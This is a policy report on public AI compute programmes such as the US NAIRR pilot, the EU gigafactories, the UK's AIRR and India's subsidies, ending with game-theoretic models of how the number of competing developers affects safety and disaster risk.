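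The regional hubs that the NSF announced in August 2026 could increase the supply of compute, but only indirectly. Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) reports that the agency will support up to 10 hubs with $4 million to $12 million each over five years. Federal money will pay for coordination, teacher training and workforce programmes, while states, universities, charities and companies provide the machines. A region without a rich partner may therefore struggle to build a useful hub.

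Second-hand reports also describe a $400 million increase for NAIRR in fiscal 2026. Neither the NSF's nor San Diego's announcement of the Operations Center mentions an increase, so the figure remains unconfirmed.

### How a researcher gets an allocation

Suppose a group at a small university wants to train a model to detect disease in medical images. The project qualifies because it involves AI and the group works at a US institution. Applicants don't need US citizenship to use most of the pilot's resources, and some companies can apply too.

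*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of award: research projects, courses, short start-up projects, and "deep partnerships" in which researchers work closely with a company. The imaging group would probably begin with a start-up project, which gives it up to three months on one machine. It fills in an online form and hears back within two weeks. It can then train on a small part of its data, measure how long that takes, and work out how much compute the full project needs.

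The full request is a proposal of up to three pages. The group explains its scientific goal, calculates the compute and storage it needs, says what technical help it wants, and describes the team's experience. At least two reviewers judge the following points:

- whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas;
- whether the method is feasible and the team can start at once;
- whether the team has relevant experience;
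- whether it really needs NAIRR's resources;
- whether it has justified the amount it wants.

Reviewers look closely at how applicants calculate the computing time they request. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, criticise a sample request for 18,000 hours on servers that each have four A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, because the applicants mention similar experiments but never show how they used them to calculate the total. The request would have occupied all 48 A100s listed for the Texas center's machine for about two months.

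A committee then matches the successful projects to machines. Every supplier, including the companies, has a representative on it, but a group that wants only government-funded resources can ask to keep its proposal hidden from the companies. The committee may give a project less than it requested or choose another machine. If the first choice is too busy, the pilot moves the project to other resources "to the extent possible", according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

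A group that applies by the 15th of a month usually gets a decision by the end of the next month, and setting up its accounts takes another one to three weeks. The group must use its allocation within 12 months, report on its progress and make its results openly available. The task force had also wanted agencies to be able to award compute credits together with research grants, so that grant winners would not have to win a separate competition for compute.

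### Who supplies the compute

Most of the large public machines are at universities. In January 2026 the list included 608 Grace Hopper chips (which combine an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor) at the Texas center, 456 H100s at the University of Illinois, 136 at San Diego, and 80 each at Pittsburgh and Purdue University. These add up to 1,360 newer accelerators. The pilot also offers about 900 A100s and various older or less common chips, including Intel's Gaudi and the very large processors from the start-up Cerebras.

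Private partners also contribute some cloud computing. In January 2026, IBM, Microsoft and a smaller company, Voltage Park, were accepting requests, while Amazon, Google and Nvidia's DGX Cloud were "on pause". Dahan and colleagues give no reason for the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic offer access to their models, and other partners provide software or datasets.

Voltage Park says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it is contributing one million H100-hours. The 1,360 accelerators in the newer public machines could supply nearly 12 million hours a year running nonstop. The donation equals about 8 percent of that maximum annual supply, which is substantial for a company much smaller than Microsoft.

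### What an allocation can pay for

The NSF's announcements don't give an average award, but we can estimate a rough upper limit from the number of machines. The pilot gained about 500 research teams and educators in its most recent year. If they had shared the newer public accelerators equally, with no other users, each would have received about 24,000 hours. The average from those machines is probably lower, because the NSF also allocates some NAIRR machines through another programme. Individual research projects can still get more than the average, since many courses need little computing time.

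Michael and Middelkoop's example of an excellent request gives a better idea of what a serious academic project needs. The applicants had found that training their model once took about 500 hours on an A100. They planned about 200 runs to compare designs and datasets, and asked to split the work between 50,000 hours on Nvidia GPUs and 25,000 hours on Intel accelerators in San Diego.

At an illustrative $2.50 an hour, the Nvidia part alone would cost $125,000 to rent. Few academic groups could easily find that much, so an award of this size could determine whether the project happens. But OpenAI's machines could do the same amount of work in about a minute, assuming an H100 is twice as fast as an A100.

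Training a language model from scratch takes much more. A common rule of thumb is

*training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A modest model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. An A100 that sustains 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 93,000 hours. The 50,000 GPU-hours in the example would cover just over half of one run, with nothing left for mistakes or comparisons. All 456 H100s at Illinois could finish the run in a little over four days, but every other user would have to wait.

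NAIRR is therefore well suited to adapting existing models, testing them and training small ones. Universities also wanted to run larger experiments. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop, recommended pilot projects that would start with AI work that immediately needed more scale. The task force had also wanted NAIRR to support both large numbers of users and the training of resource-intensive models.

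Some projects don't need accelerators. In another of Michael and Middelkoop's examples, a group that runs a data service with around a million users a month asks for $16,000 of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year so that it can add an AI assistant. A group like this can use a far more capable model than it could train itself, but it can't inspect the model's internals or control when OpenAI replaces the model.

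### Results so far

The pilot connected more than 400 research teams and educators with resources in its first 18 months, and about 900 in its first two and a half years. It added roughly 42 a month in the latest year, up from 22 a month earlier. It also expanded from 48 states to all 50. The NSF counts more than 800 research projects and "thousands of innovators and students".

These figures show that people use NAIRR, but little about what it has achieved. A project that received a few hours of computing counts the same as one that received 50,000. The NSF wants the Operations Center to develop better measures, which might include discoveries, new companies and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR.

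Demand is also hard to judge. The NSF says the pilot has demonstrated demand, but doesn't say how many proposals it rejected or how many GPU-hours applicants requested. Comparing hours requested with hours granted would show how severe the shortage is, but would still miss researchers who never applied because they knew the available machines were too small.

There is no official figure for the share of projects on AI safety and security either. In an early call, the NAIRR Pilot gave these subjects a central place and asked for work on more reliable models, models whose workings people can interpret, resistance to attacks, and ways to assure that models meet safety guarantees. Only one of the six focus areas on the January 2026 list mentioned interpretability, security and trust, and it also covered AI methods for scientific discovery. The emphasis has clearly moved towards using AI in science,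 though the number of safety projects may still have grown as the pilot expanded. Someone could estimate the share from the public list of awards, which gives each project's abstract and allocation.

### Does NAIRR subsidize the large cloud companies?

The strongest early criticism came from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021). Data & Society is a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology. In a submission to the task force, the two groups argued that the government would have to license NAIRR's infrastructure from the same large companies whose power it hoped to reduce. They said public money would then help those companies expand, and that the companies would be harder to regulate because researchers depended on them.

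They had good reason to expect this. Stanford's John Etchemendy, a leading supporter of the research cloud, had said building a supercomputer center would be a "huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. The National Security Commission on AI wanted partnerships with companies, partly to avoid the cost of starting a government data center. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on it.

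The task force proposed using many suppliers to address the risk of dependence. Federal agencies would fund universities, national laboratories and companies, and one organisation would connect their machines through a common website. New funding rounds every two years would address Etchemendy's worry about obsolete equipment. The plan still allowed contracts with cloud providers, so its effect on those providers would depend on how agencies divided the money.

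Universities run most of the accelerators listed for the pilot, and Microsoft was the only one of the three largest cloud providers accepting requests in January 2026. AI Now and Data & Society were therefore mostly wrong to predict that there was no realistic way to provide enough compute independently of the large technology companies in the short or medium term. The companies also contribute their services in kind, so the pilot isn't simply paying them for licences. But the NSF doesn't publish how many hours each supplier provides, and private cloud services could account for more of the actual use than the list suggests.

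Some public money supports private platforms. In December 2024 the NSF funded staff in San Diego to help researchers use Nvidia's DGX Cloud (Bruch, 2024, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*). By September 2025, new requests for DGX Cloud were paused. A public machine can also become unavailable, but a university that runs one doesn't depend on a donor's continued interest.

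Nvidia benefits from the public machines too, because most of them use its chips. AI Now's criticism therefore fits the chip market better than the cloud market. The pilot's Intel and Cerebras machines give researchers some experience with alternatives but are a small part of the total.

AI Now was right that NAIRR would leave the market mostly unchanged. NAIRR's 1,360 newer accelerators provide less than 0.01 percent of the world's AI compute. Even if Congress had provided the full $2.25 billion and NAIRR had spent it all on H100s at $39,000 each, it would have bought about 58,000, or 0.3 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. NAIRR can make a big difference to an academic group, but it gives Amazon and Microsoft no reason to change their prices.

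The critics also doubted that more compute was the best use of the money. They wanted funding for law, history, the social sciences, scholarships, and community groups that document harm from AI. They thought large shared machines would encourage more research that depends on large machines. This concern is reasonable, but some work on AI's harms also needs compute. The task force hoped NAIRR would support independent audits and tests for bias, and an auditor without compute has to rely on what the developer allows.

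The House version of the CREATE AI Act could make the 2021 criticism more accurate. If NAIRR had to rely on donations, companies could decide how much compute it offered and which research it could support. Fewer applicants could then choose a purely public machine to keep their proposals hidden from those companies, an option that matters most to researchers who investigate them.

Public funding raises a similar problem. Brandi Geurkink, who leads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need safeguards against government influence as well as corporate influence. In April 2025, the NSF began cancelling grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity. Government Executive reports that some of these grants dealt with detecting deepfakes. A researcher with access to several public and private suppliers would be less exposed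 to a policy change at any one of them.

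## Sovereign and public compute programmes in other countries and in US states

Several governments have gone further than the US federal pilot. The UK and Switzerland own larger machines, India pays part of the rent on private ones, and the European Union wants to help companies build as many as seven "gigafactories". New York and California also have plans. These programmes can clearly help researchers and small companies, but they are probably too small to change who controls most of the world's compute.

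### The case for a public option

A public option is a service that a government offers alongside private ones, as with public libraries and bookshops. Narechania and Sitaraman include public options among their antimonopoly tools for AI. A public option lets customers who dislike Amazon's or Google's terms use a government service instead, without anyone having to prove in an antitrust case that the company has behaved badly.

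The Public AI Network, a group that wants governments to build AI as public infrastructure, argues in *Public AI* that power is becoming concentrated faster because of structural features of AI development, including the high costs of computing, data and compliance. If so, breaking up one company would leave these causes in place, while public compute would at least address the cost of computing.

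Governments have long paid for computers to forecast the weather and study the climate, as *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), a report from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, notes. A newer argument for public compute is that it could close the "compute divide" between a few companies and everyone else. For *Computing Commons* (2025), the institute interviewed policymakers and experts in several countries. It wants governments to judge these programmes by their benefit to the public, which the number of accelerators doesn't measure.

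A small public cluster can serve people who can't afford commercial prices, such as a linguist with no research budget, but it takes a much larger one to push those prices down. Suppose cloud providers charge $2.50 an hour for an accelerator and a public cluster can cover its costs at $1.75. If the cluster has room for only 1 percent of customers, it fills up immediately and everyone else still pays $2.50. The cloud providers would have to cut their prices only if a good share of their customers could switch to the public cluster.

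### Paying for private compute

India's government relies mainly on privately owned machines. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.25 billion, over five years. Data-centre companies offer accelerators at prices set through tenders, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the pool had more than 38,000 accelerators, and users paid well under a dollar an hour for each. One of the largest allocations, 4,096 H100s, went to Sarvam AI, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages.

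A subsidy like this works quickly because the machines already exist. However, it adds to demand without necessarily adding to supply. If every accelerator in the country is already rented, a 40 percent subsidy lets some customers outbid others, and much of the money goes to the owners through higher prices. India's tenders reduce that risk. The programme may also encourage companies to buy more machines, since they can expect subsidized customers to rent them.

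Canada combines subsidies with public ownership. Its strategy of December 2024 set aside C$2 billion, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, up to C$700 million for private and academic data-centre projects, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. The government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto laboratory, to use a new data centre in Ontario. This counts as sovereign compute, although Cohere depends on a US cloud provider, CoreWeave, to run the data centre.

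### Machines that governments own

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of two university machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 Grace Hopper chips, the same kind the Texas center uses. Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel accelerators. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), the OECD's entry on the programme, lists the programme's users as public researchers, universities and small and medium-sized companies. The government has committed £1 billion to make the resource at least 20 times larger by 2030.

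The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* sets aside about twice this amount for public compute. Up to £750 million will pay for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government has also guaranteed compute for its Sovereign AI Unit and for the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The guarantee lets the institute run tests without renting machines from a company whose models it is testing.

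Switzerland's Alps supercomputer in Lugano has 10,752 GH200s, making it almost twice the size of Isambard-AI. In September 2025 the country's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public language model trained on Alps, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and published the models, the code and enough documentation to reconstruct the training data. Most companies that release open-weight models don't disclose their training data, so researchers can use Apertus to study questions they can't study with those models, such as whether a particular bias came from the training text.

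The EU also funds public compute through its AI Factories, which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers and technical help. EuroHPC JU, the EU body that organises the programme, counts 19 AI Factories in 16 countries and puts the investment at €2.6 billion. The most powerful supercomputer is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

### The EU's gigafactories

The gigafactories would be several times larger than JUPITER. The Commission opened bidding on 30 July 2026 for four medium and three large projects. According to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a medium project must start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000. A large one must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000.

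EuroHPC JU limits the public role in the gigafactories to that of an "anchor customer" rather than a part-owner, although journalists often describe them as public-private partnerships. The EU and member states promise to buy computing time for five years, which gives the operators a guaranteed income they can use to attract investors. The companies must pay to build and run the site, which EuroHPC JU expects to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. A government can still become a part-owner by joining a bid. Spain's consortium, for example, includes the national and Catalan governments as well as Santander, Telefónica and two other companies, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

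The Commission hopes for €30 billion of investment, a third of it public. But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states have to match. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028. The EU's payments also can't exceed 17 percent of what a project spends on computing equipment. To receive the advertised maximum of €1 billion, a large project would have to spend almost €5.9 billion on equipment, which is more than EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate for a whole site.

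The public would get a fairly small part of each machine. In the first phase of a large project, the EU and member states would pay at least €400 million over five years. At an illustrative €2 an hour, that would buy 200 million accelerator-hours, or about 4,600 of the 40,000 accelerators running continuously. The share could be lower, because EuroHPC JU also wants managed software and ready-to-use AI services.

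Companies have been slow to commit. The Commission expected four or five groups to express interest in 2025, and 77 did. Yet nobody had submitted a bid by 22 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The deadline for large projects has since moved from 12 November to 3 December and then to 30 December, as ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports. The deadline for medium projects is 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

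Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, called the delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She hoped projects could start within a year. Operators have up to 18 months after signing to open, so the first gigafactory might not be running until spring 2029.

Some potential bidders doubt that they will find enough customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* quotes industry experts who said that very few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. The experts also objected to a rule that they said splits capacity equally between training and using models. The tender does set an equal split for medium projects, but it is between development platforms and ready-made AI services, and it applies only to the computing time the public buys. The operator can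 sell the rest as it likes. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is also wary of the economics, although the Swedish operator Telia has formed a consortium to bid.

### New York and California

New York's Empire AI is a nonprofit consortium of universities and research institutes. The state, the members and private donors such as the Simons Foundation have promised it more than $500 million. Its first machine, Alpha, opened at the University at Buffalo in late 2024 with 96 H100s. Its second, Beta, has 288 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to roughly 650 H100s, or about half of the newer public accelerators in the federal pilot. Only researchers at member institutions can use it.

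SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, contains both California's rules for frontier developers and its plan for public compute. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) traces the law to a more controversial bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 provides for a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, and to submit its plan by 1 January 2027. The law doesn't fund any accelerators, and even the planning depends on money from the legislature.

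SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. OpenAI has to comply whether or not California builds the CalCompute cluster, and a biologist who used the cluster wouldn't become subject to these duties, because they cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The connection between the duties and the cluster is mostly political. Critics often claim that safety rules protect large companies, and that claim is harder to make about a bill that also offers compute to small ones.

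California's public colleges may get their own AI sooner. CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. By comparison, the California State University system has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million through 2029. The community colleges would avoid the cost of training by running existing open-weight models, as UC San Diego already does with its TritonGPT assistant. An adviser to the colleges admits that such systems are less intuitive than ChatGPT, but this public option could work at a modest size. A college that can run its own chatbot has some bargaining power with OpenAI, even if it could never train a competing model.

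| Programme | What the government does | Public money | Accelerators | Who gets access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidizes private compute | About $1.25 billion, for compute and other aims | More than 38,000 | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | Operating |
| Canada's strategy | Subsidizes private compute and funds public machines | C$2 billion | Spread over several projects | Companies and researchers | First awards made |
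| UK AIRR | Owns machines | £1 billion for expansion | 5,448 GH200s and 1,024 Intel chips | Researchers, smaller companies | Operating; expansion due by 2030 |
| Switzerland's Alps | Owns the machine | About CHF 100 million | 10,752 GH200s | Mainly researchers | Operating; produced Apertus |
| EU gigafactories | Buys time from private operators | About €1 billion firm from the EU, plus national money | At least 220,000 H100-equivalents planned for the first phase | Public bodies, researchers, companies | Bidding open |
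| Empire AI | Shares funding with universities and donors | Most of more than $500 million | 96 H100s and 288 Blackwells in the first two machines | Member institutions | Operating |
| CalCompute | Plans a public cluster | None in the law itself | None | To be decided | Plan due 1 January 2027 |

### Could these machines train a frontier model?

The time a training run takes depends on the number of accelerators, their speed and the share of that speed the run can use:

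*training time = training compute ÷ (accelerators × speed × utilization)*

An H100 or GH200 can perform just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format that developers often use for training. A large run might achieve 40 percent of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Advertised speeds can be misleading. Isambard-AI's 21 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second assumes less precise 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some zeros. Its 16-bit peak without the shortcut is about a quarter as high.

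At 40 percent utilization, Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips provide about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in SB 53, would therefore take about 530 days. The same calculation gives these results for other machines:

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI's allocation in India | 4,096 | 706 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 531 |
| Alps | 10,752 | 269 |
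| JUPITER | 24,000 | 121 |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 72 |
| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 29 |

These times assume nobody else uses the machine and nothing breaks. A public supercomputer has hundreds of other users, so keeping them out for nine months would be hard to justify. The chips also need to be close together, since they exchange results constantly during training. India couldn't easily combine 38,000 accelerators that belong to many different companies. Telia's consortium would spread its gigafactory over Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia, although EuroHPC JU requires at least one site with 75,000 H100-equivalents at full size.

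A large gigafactory could therefore train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and governments could afford it. The run would need about 69 million accelerator-hours, which would cost nearly €140 million at €2 an hour. The 200 million hours in the earlier example would cover almost three such runs. However, EuroHPC JU asks operators only to make their best efforts to free up enough of the machine at once. A member state that wanted to train a very large model would have to negotiate with an operator whose commercial customers also wanted the chips.

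By the time a gigafactory opens, 10²⁶ FLOP will probably be well short of the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run of that size would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips and more than seven years on Isambard-AI. A laboratory also needs compute for experiments before the final run and for serving customers afterwards. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 17 times the minimum compute of a large gigafactory at full size.

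Today's public machines are better suited to models like Apertus. Training its 70-billion-parameter version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. That is less than a third of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Isambard-AI could complete a training run the size of Apertus's in just over a month. A government that wants a good model in its own language, or one that outsiders can fully examine, may not need a frontier training run.

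### Public budgets and the world's compute

The main commitments in Europe, India, Canada and New York total roughly $11 billion, including the AI Factories, the UK's £2 billion, and the firm EU funding for gigafactories with matching national funds. Governments will spend this over several years, and not all of it on accelerators. Anthropic alone spent nearly as much in the third quarter of 2026, and the industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

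Public programmes would lose share of the world's compute even if they met all their targets. Making the UK's AIRR 20 times larger in the five years to 2030 means growing it about 1.8 times a year, while the world's stock has been growing 3.3 times a year. If all seven gigafactories had opened at the end of 2025, their first phase would have added about 1 percent to the world's total. If the stock keeps growing at its recent pace, the same machines would make up about 0.03 percent of it at the end of 2028. Growth may well slow before then, but it would have to slow dramatically for the gigafactories to affect world prices.

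They could make more difference to smaller cloud companies. Telia's partners include Nscale and Verda, two young European cloud providers, which would gain a guaranteed public customer for five years. A few such companies could give European users a real alternative to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, even if the world market hardly changed. But EuroHPC JU also allows those three to rent capacity in a gigafactory as anchor customers. If one of them took half of a site, public money would have helped a company that already had plenty of compute to get more.

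### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Nearly all the machines in these programmes run on American chips. The Swiss and New York machines and the UK's largest AI machine use Nvidia chips, and the main alternatives, such as the Intel accelerators in Dawn, also come from US companies. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) notes that the gigafactories will use American chips too. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission, following a trade deal with the US, has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders can get hardware.

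This gives the US government considerable influence over sovereign compute elsewhere. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, including Switzerland, India, Portugal and Poland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, but a future administration could introduce a similar one. Owning accelerators offers a government some protection because it can keep using them, though it would still need permission to replace them a few years later.

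Dependence on American cloud companies creates a different risk, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a US company to hand over data even if it stores that data abroad. EuroHPC JU tries to prevent this by requiring a European-controlled company to lead each gigafactory and by keeping operational data in the EU under a member state's jurisdiction. However, anchor customers, including the hyperscalers, may run their part of a site outside the general sovereignty conditions. A hospital that rented compute from Microsoft inside a gigafactory might therefore get much less legal protection than one that rented from the operator.

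The requirements for European technology are stricter for software than for chips. Bidders are expected to have a European-controlled software stack, meaning the programs that manage the machines and run AI on them, within four years of opening. EuroHPC JU encourages them to add European chips when these are good enough. It also lets non-EU companies take part, and Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) mentions American, British, Japanese and Indian firms. Without non-EU companies, Europe might get its compute later or not at all. The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories but wrote to EuroHPC JU about sovereignty in the selection of the winners (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026).

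### AI Now's objection to national AI races

AI Now's researchers distrust the industry's talk of an arms race, and they think that governments racing one another will strengthen the companies those governments want to be independent of. A country that believes it is falling behind has little time to ask whether its hospitals or schools need a huge cluster, and it will usually buy from whoever can deliver soonest. Nvidia has promoted "sovereign AI" to governments around the world, and in August 2025 it expected more than $20 billion in revenue from such projects that year.

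The Commission considers the race real, and Virkkunen calls access to gigafactory-scale compute "a strategic necessity for Europe" in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission expects large, predictable orders to encourage European companies to design AI processors and eventually manufacture them in the EU. If that happened, buying Nvidia's chips now could reduce dependence on Nvidia later. But the gigafactories can succeed commercially without European chips, so the tender gives operators little reason to risk buying them.

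The UK government says it will direct public compute towards the research and innovation with the greatest impact. That partly answers AI Now's concern about buying machines without a purpose, though the government still has to decide what counts as impact. *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that the country has strong research and investment but needs to connect them with procurement, competition policy and international partnerships.

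AI Now's objection is most persuasive against programmes justified as a way to keep up with the frontier, because their budgets are far too small for that and much of the money goes to Nvidia. It applies less to Apertus and the California colleges' network. Both can be useful without keeping up with the frontier, and both give people a model that no large technology company can withdraw.

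## Whether more holders of compute means more dangerous racing

Spreading compute could make AI more dangerous in two ways. A developer with more rivals may cut back on testing and other precautions for fear of falling behind. And if more people can train powerful models, somebody is more likely to build a dangerous one, carelessly or on purpose. Simple mathematical models of both dangers give good reason to worry about another laboratory that can compete at the frontier, but much less about a university with a few hundred accelerators.

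### A race between two teams, then five

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

*score = c − s*

Precautions therefore reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers can't cause one because they never finish their AIs.

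A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of the *n* teams then chooses

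*s = µ ÷ (e × n)*

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose *µ* and *e* are both 1, and two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one team lowered its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it would gain 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and in those cases the risk of disaster would rise by one percentage point, so it would also lose 0.005. Because the gain and loss are equal, the team has no reason to change its safety level.

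With five teams at the same safety level, the gain from cutting corners is still 0.005, but each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so its expected loss from the extra risk is just 0.002. All five keep cutting corners until safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster reaches 80 percent.

Other assumptions give different results:

| What each team knows | *µ* | *e* | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
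|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 6 | 0.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

In the last row, extra teams make the race safer. A high *µ* means capability matters much more than cutting corners, so only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one. But when capability matters less, or when all teams know each other's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues find extra teams increase the danger. They recommend encouraging teams to merge.

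The first rival adds most of the risk. Under the assumptions in the first row, going from one team to two raises the risk from 0 to 50 percent, while going from five to six raises it only from 80 to 83 percent. The model therefore supports centralization more strongly than it supports keeping a sixth laboratory out of an existing race. Even the argument for centralization assumes that a team with no rivals can make its AI completely safe by taking its time, and a real project might not know how.

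The model fits public compute poorly because it draws every team's capability from the same range. A university group has no realistic chance of beating OpenAI, so it gives OpenAI no reason to hurry. This is clearest in the version where every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk. A newcomer at 0.7 would shrink the lead to 0.2 and raise the risk to 80 percent, while one at 0.1 would leave both unchanged.

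So public compute adds to the danger in this version only if it lifts a team into first or second place, and today's public machines are far too small to do that. Some antitrust remedies could have a larger effect. A nondiscrimination obligation that gave the second-best laboratory chips as new as the leader's would narrow the gap that lets the leader be careful. Selling DeepMind wouldn't add a team, since DeepMind is already racing. AI Now blames hasty releases partly on cloud providers' ownership of model businesses, but in this model ownership matters only if it changes a team's capability or its enmity towards the others.

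### When cheaper compute reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams get their capabilities by chance. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each developer instead buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses.

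Two equations describe what compute buys:

*performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β*

*safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ*

The safety figure is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive a developer is, while *α* and *β* determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The most important number, *θ*, measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as its performance improves.

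Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper compute reduces safety if *θ* is greater than *α/β* and increases it if *θ* is smaller.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so *θ* has to exceed 1 for cheaper compute to be harmful. The price falls, and two developers each buy four times as much compute for both performance and safety. Their performance doubles. If *θ* is 2, the extra safety compute doubles each developer's odds of avoiding disaster, but the better performance divides those odds by four, so the odds halve. Odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, and the chance that neither developer causes a disaster falls from 81 to 67 percent. If *θ* is only 0.5, the same price cut raises that chance to 86 percent. Real developers would also change how they divided their compute, which would alter the figures but not the direction of the effect.

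Nobody has a reliable estimate of *θ*. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that a language model's helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as it grows, which suggests that safety might keep up with capability. But that research measured chatbots' answers, and an agent that can operate other computers may be much harder to make safe.

The effect of subsidizing one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. An enormous subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A modest one can make things worse by bringing a weaker developer closer to the leader. Jensen and colleagues tested a subsidy that halved the price of compute for one of two developers, where one was twice as productive as the other. Helping the more productive developer gave the best result when *θ* was moderately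 high, but helping neither was best when *θ* was very high.

Even a subsidy for the more careful developer can backfire, because its rival may respond by cutting corners on safety and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. The intuition that governments should help careful developers is most reliable when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy.

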